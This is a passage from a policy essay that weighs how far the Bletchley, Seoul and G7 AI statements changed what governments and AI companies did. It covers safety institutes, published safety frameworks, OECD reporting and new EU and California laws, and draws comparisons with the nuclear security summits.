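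The summits still seem to have changed what states did. While they were running, 13 countries and Taiwan gave up all their highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Materials* calls Ukraine a vivid example, because leaders' desire for good relations with Obama helped overcome long-standing political obstacles. Tobey quotes Gary Samore, who managed the early summits for the White House, as saying that their main value was to force action, since leaders wanted achievements to show. Many of the removals might have happened eventually without the summits, but a few years' delay would have given thieves more time to steal the material.

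Two features of nuclear security made this easier than it would be for AI. Officials can weigh uranium and record that it has left a country. Tobey also points out that a state that guards its uranium better becomes safer even if no other state does the same. An AI developer that holds back a model may lose customers to a competitor. The AI summit declarations contain no national pledges that outsiders could count in this way.

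### Institutes with new names

The AI safety institutes are the most visible thing governments have built since 2023. The British government founded the first in the month of the Bletchley summit and also produced the summit's Declaration, but its Frontier AI Taskforce was already at work, so the Declaration didn't cause the institute. Outside Britain, the summit may have mattered more. MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* describes close to a dozen agencies set up after it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that ten other countries created similar bodies, often with British help. This suggests that officials copied a working example, which is a more likely influence than the Declaration's mild wording.

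Germany is a useful test because it endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts and its leader joined in commending the new institutes. It did not formally decide to create its own until 8 June 2026 (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026). The issue had gained wider attention during a debate about cyberattacks on German banks with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model (Wählisch, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, 2026). A specific threat to its financial system probably did more to prompt Germany's decision than two years of statements.

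The British institute then replaced "safety" in its name with "security" in February 2025, according to BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science*. That December the network dropped the word too, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The summits had already dropped "safety" from their titles, so the institutes were following their governments.

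The network continued its work after its name changed. By July 2026, its meetings had produced a best-practice document on testing models, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The document is close to the joint testing guidelines that ministers had planned in Seoul two years earlier. Progress between pairs of countries has also been slow. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), the two governments were still "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

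Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute, the best known of its kind, with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But three years after its foundation, it still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. The endorsers at Bletchley and Seoul did not give any institute that power. The British institute therefore depends on companies' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its access is under threat.

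### Who published a framework

The companies' promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check than anything the ministers wrote. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit, graded the original sixteen signatories when the deadline passed. Ten had failed to meet every part of the promise and six received an F. Anthropic received the best grade, a B−. Of the twenty companies that eventually signed, METR's later *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve with a published framework and six with none. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents on other aspects of AI safety or governance. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found.

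Some companies could easily keep the promise they made at Seoul to publish a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first frameworks to September 2023, eight months before the summit, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had one by the time they signed. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had to write new ones, which they released in February 2025, within days of the deadline. That timing is some of the best evidence that any text from Seoul changed what anyone did.

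The Seoul summit had less influence on what the companies' frameworks cover. Most frameworks concentrate on CBRN misuse and cyberattack. The Seoul commitments do not name any weapons, so the companies did not take these categories from them. Several companies had already promised the White House in 2023 to test for most of these dangers.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this is a demanding standard for a young field. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so immature science cannot fully explain the low scores. No company reached 25% on defining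 how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds rely on words like "severe" without measurable conditions, which is the gap the ministers had planned to fill.

A good document also doesn't prove that a company behaves well. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its own framework, and that Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission independent reviews. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored sixteen companies' public behaviour against the earlier American promises. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Companies have reasons to keep security measures quiet, so some may have done more than the auditors could see.

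The most demanding promise companies made in Seoul was to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not bring its risks below their thresholds. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to June 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some had made a pause conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received the lowest grade, complained that the method penalises open models. These are good reasons to treat the grades with caution, but Stelling and colleagues had separately found that some companies weakened their promises between versions without a clear justification.

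This is roughly what Downs and colleagues would have predicted. Publishing a document takes little effort for a large company, and most of the large signatories published one. A company that stops work alone falls behind its rivals, and no one makes the others keep the promise.

### Reports to the OECD

The G7 leaders kept their promise to work on tools for monitoring the Hiroshima code for AI developers. In February 2025 the OECD opened a scheme in which developers answer a questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incidents. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

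The table uses the Future of Life Institute's evidence to show what seven large signatories of the Seoul commitments had done by June 2026.

| Company | Framework promised in Seoul | Report to the OECD | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | published | submitted | signed |
| OpenAI | published | submitted | signed |
| Google DeepMind | published | submitted | signed |
| Meta | published | none | declined |
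| xAI | published | none | signed the safety chapter only |
| Mistral | not published | none | signed |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | not published | none | no public position |

The three companies that reported to the OECD were the same three that had frameworks before the Seoul summit. They already published a good deal, so the scheme mainly put their information into a comparable form. Meta, xAI and Mistral, all based in G7 countries, did not take part. Because the scheme is voluntary and companies describe their own practices, it is least useful for learning about developers that disclose little.

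The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has the support of 49 countries and regions through a "Friends Group" that Japan launched in May 2024, according to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. But the G7's own interest faded. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* reports that rules for leading AI models were mostly absent from discussions at a later summit. With little political pressure behind it, the scheme has to rely on companies wanting to look responsible.

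### From pledges to law

Laws in Europe and the United States now require or rely on the kind of safety framework that companies promised in Seoul. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must manage "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2027.

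These laws cover familiar dangers. Signatories of the EU code must always assess four risks: CBRN misuse, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its list of causes includes expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon. California set numerical thresholds for the severity of harm, which the 27 governments in Seoul never did. Those thresholds do not specify how capable a model must be to create such a risk, so developers still have to judge that themselves.

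The EU and California would very probably have passed laws like these without the statements. EU governments gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies signed in Seoul, after three years of negotiation. In California, a state senator had introduced a bill requiring safety protocols in February 2024. The governor vetoed it that September but signed SB 53 a year later.

Seoul's contribution was more modest. A dozen companies had published frameworks, so officials could see what one looked like, developers could not plausibly claim that writing one was impossible, and legislators could require an existing practice rather than invent one. Something similar may have happened in China, where the industry's own AI Safety Commitments reflect the Seoul pledges, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

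The laws may already be affecting companies more than the pledges did. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Mistral never published the framework it promised in Seoul, but by signing the EU code it accepted a duty to give one to the AI Office. But a law that fines a company for breaking its own framework also gives it a reason to promise less. The four companies weakened their promises to pause in the same period, though competition may explain that just as well as the risk of fines.

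### Do statements replace binding rules?

Critics argue that non-binding statements let governments look active and give companies a reason to resist legislation. Their best example is Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit and co-hosted the one in Seoul but still has no law requiring developers to let its institute test their models. Axios similarly argues that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had built a durable alternative.

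Defenders reply that a statement makes later law easier to agree on, because governments can try out wording and get used to an idea before it binds them. Both outcomes have occurred in nuclear security. The International Atomic Energy Agency had long published non-binding recommendations on protecting nuclear material from theft. In 2005 states copied twelve principles from these recommendations into an amendment to the treaty on the subject. Ratifications rose fivefold between 2009 and 2016, while the summits were urging governments to ratify, and the amendment came into force in 2016, eleven years after its adoption. The principles are now law, but the law is rather vague: Tobey quotes Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security scholar at Harvard, as saying that the amended treaty contains "no particular standards for how secure nuclear material should be".

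The more detailed promise stayed voluntary and never became a treaty. In 2014, 35 states pledged to write the intent of the agency's main security guidelines into their national rules, and China, India and Jordan joined later. Kutchesfahani and colleagues include an essay by Laura Holgate, who led American preparations for the summits. She called the pledge one of the most powerful joint pledges, but reported little further action after the last summit, despite repeated diplomatic pressure.

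The difference seems to have been that the twelve principles could be written into a treaty, while the pledge depended on leaders' continuing attention. AI statements have followed a similar pattern so far. Legislators who were already working on AI laws included the idea of a safety framework, but there was no treaty or international body to adopt the plan for common thresholds. The claim that statements replace law is therefore too strong as a general claim, because there is no sign that the EU or California delayed legislation because of Seoul. Statements also don't lead to law automatically, and the part of the promise that became law was the part that required the least of companies.

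### Attempts to make weapons

No study has shown that any of these statements reduced attempts to make a weapon. Such an effect would be very hard to show, because attempts are rare and secret, and researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the statements.

A statement could have had this effect only if it led a company to adopt a threshold, the threshold led to a safeguard, and the safeguard stopped someone who could not get the same help elsewhere. Some evidence supports the first two steps. Anthropic and OpenAI added protections to some models in 2025, but both had begun work on their frameworks before Seoul. Much less evidence supports the third step. Anthropic has reported blocking suspicious biological work, but anyone it blocked could have tried an open model. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models also found no clear benefit to novices, so even perfect safeguards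 might have prevented little at the time.

The nuclear summits had the same problem. Nobody can count how many terrorist bombs they prevented, so their supporters counted the uranium that left each country instead. A comparable measure for AI might be the share of frontier models that outsiders test for biological and chemical misuse before release, or how long expert testers need to get past a model's safeguards. Governments could promise to publish these figures at each summit, as they once did for uranium, so that everyone could see when a target was missed.
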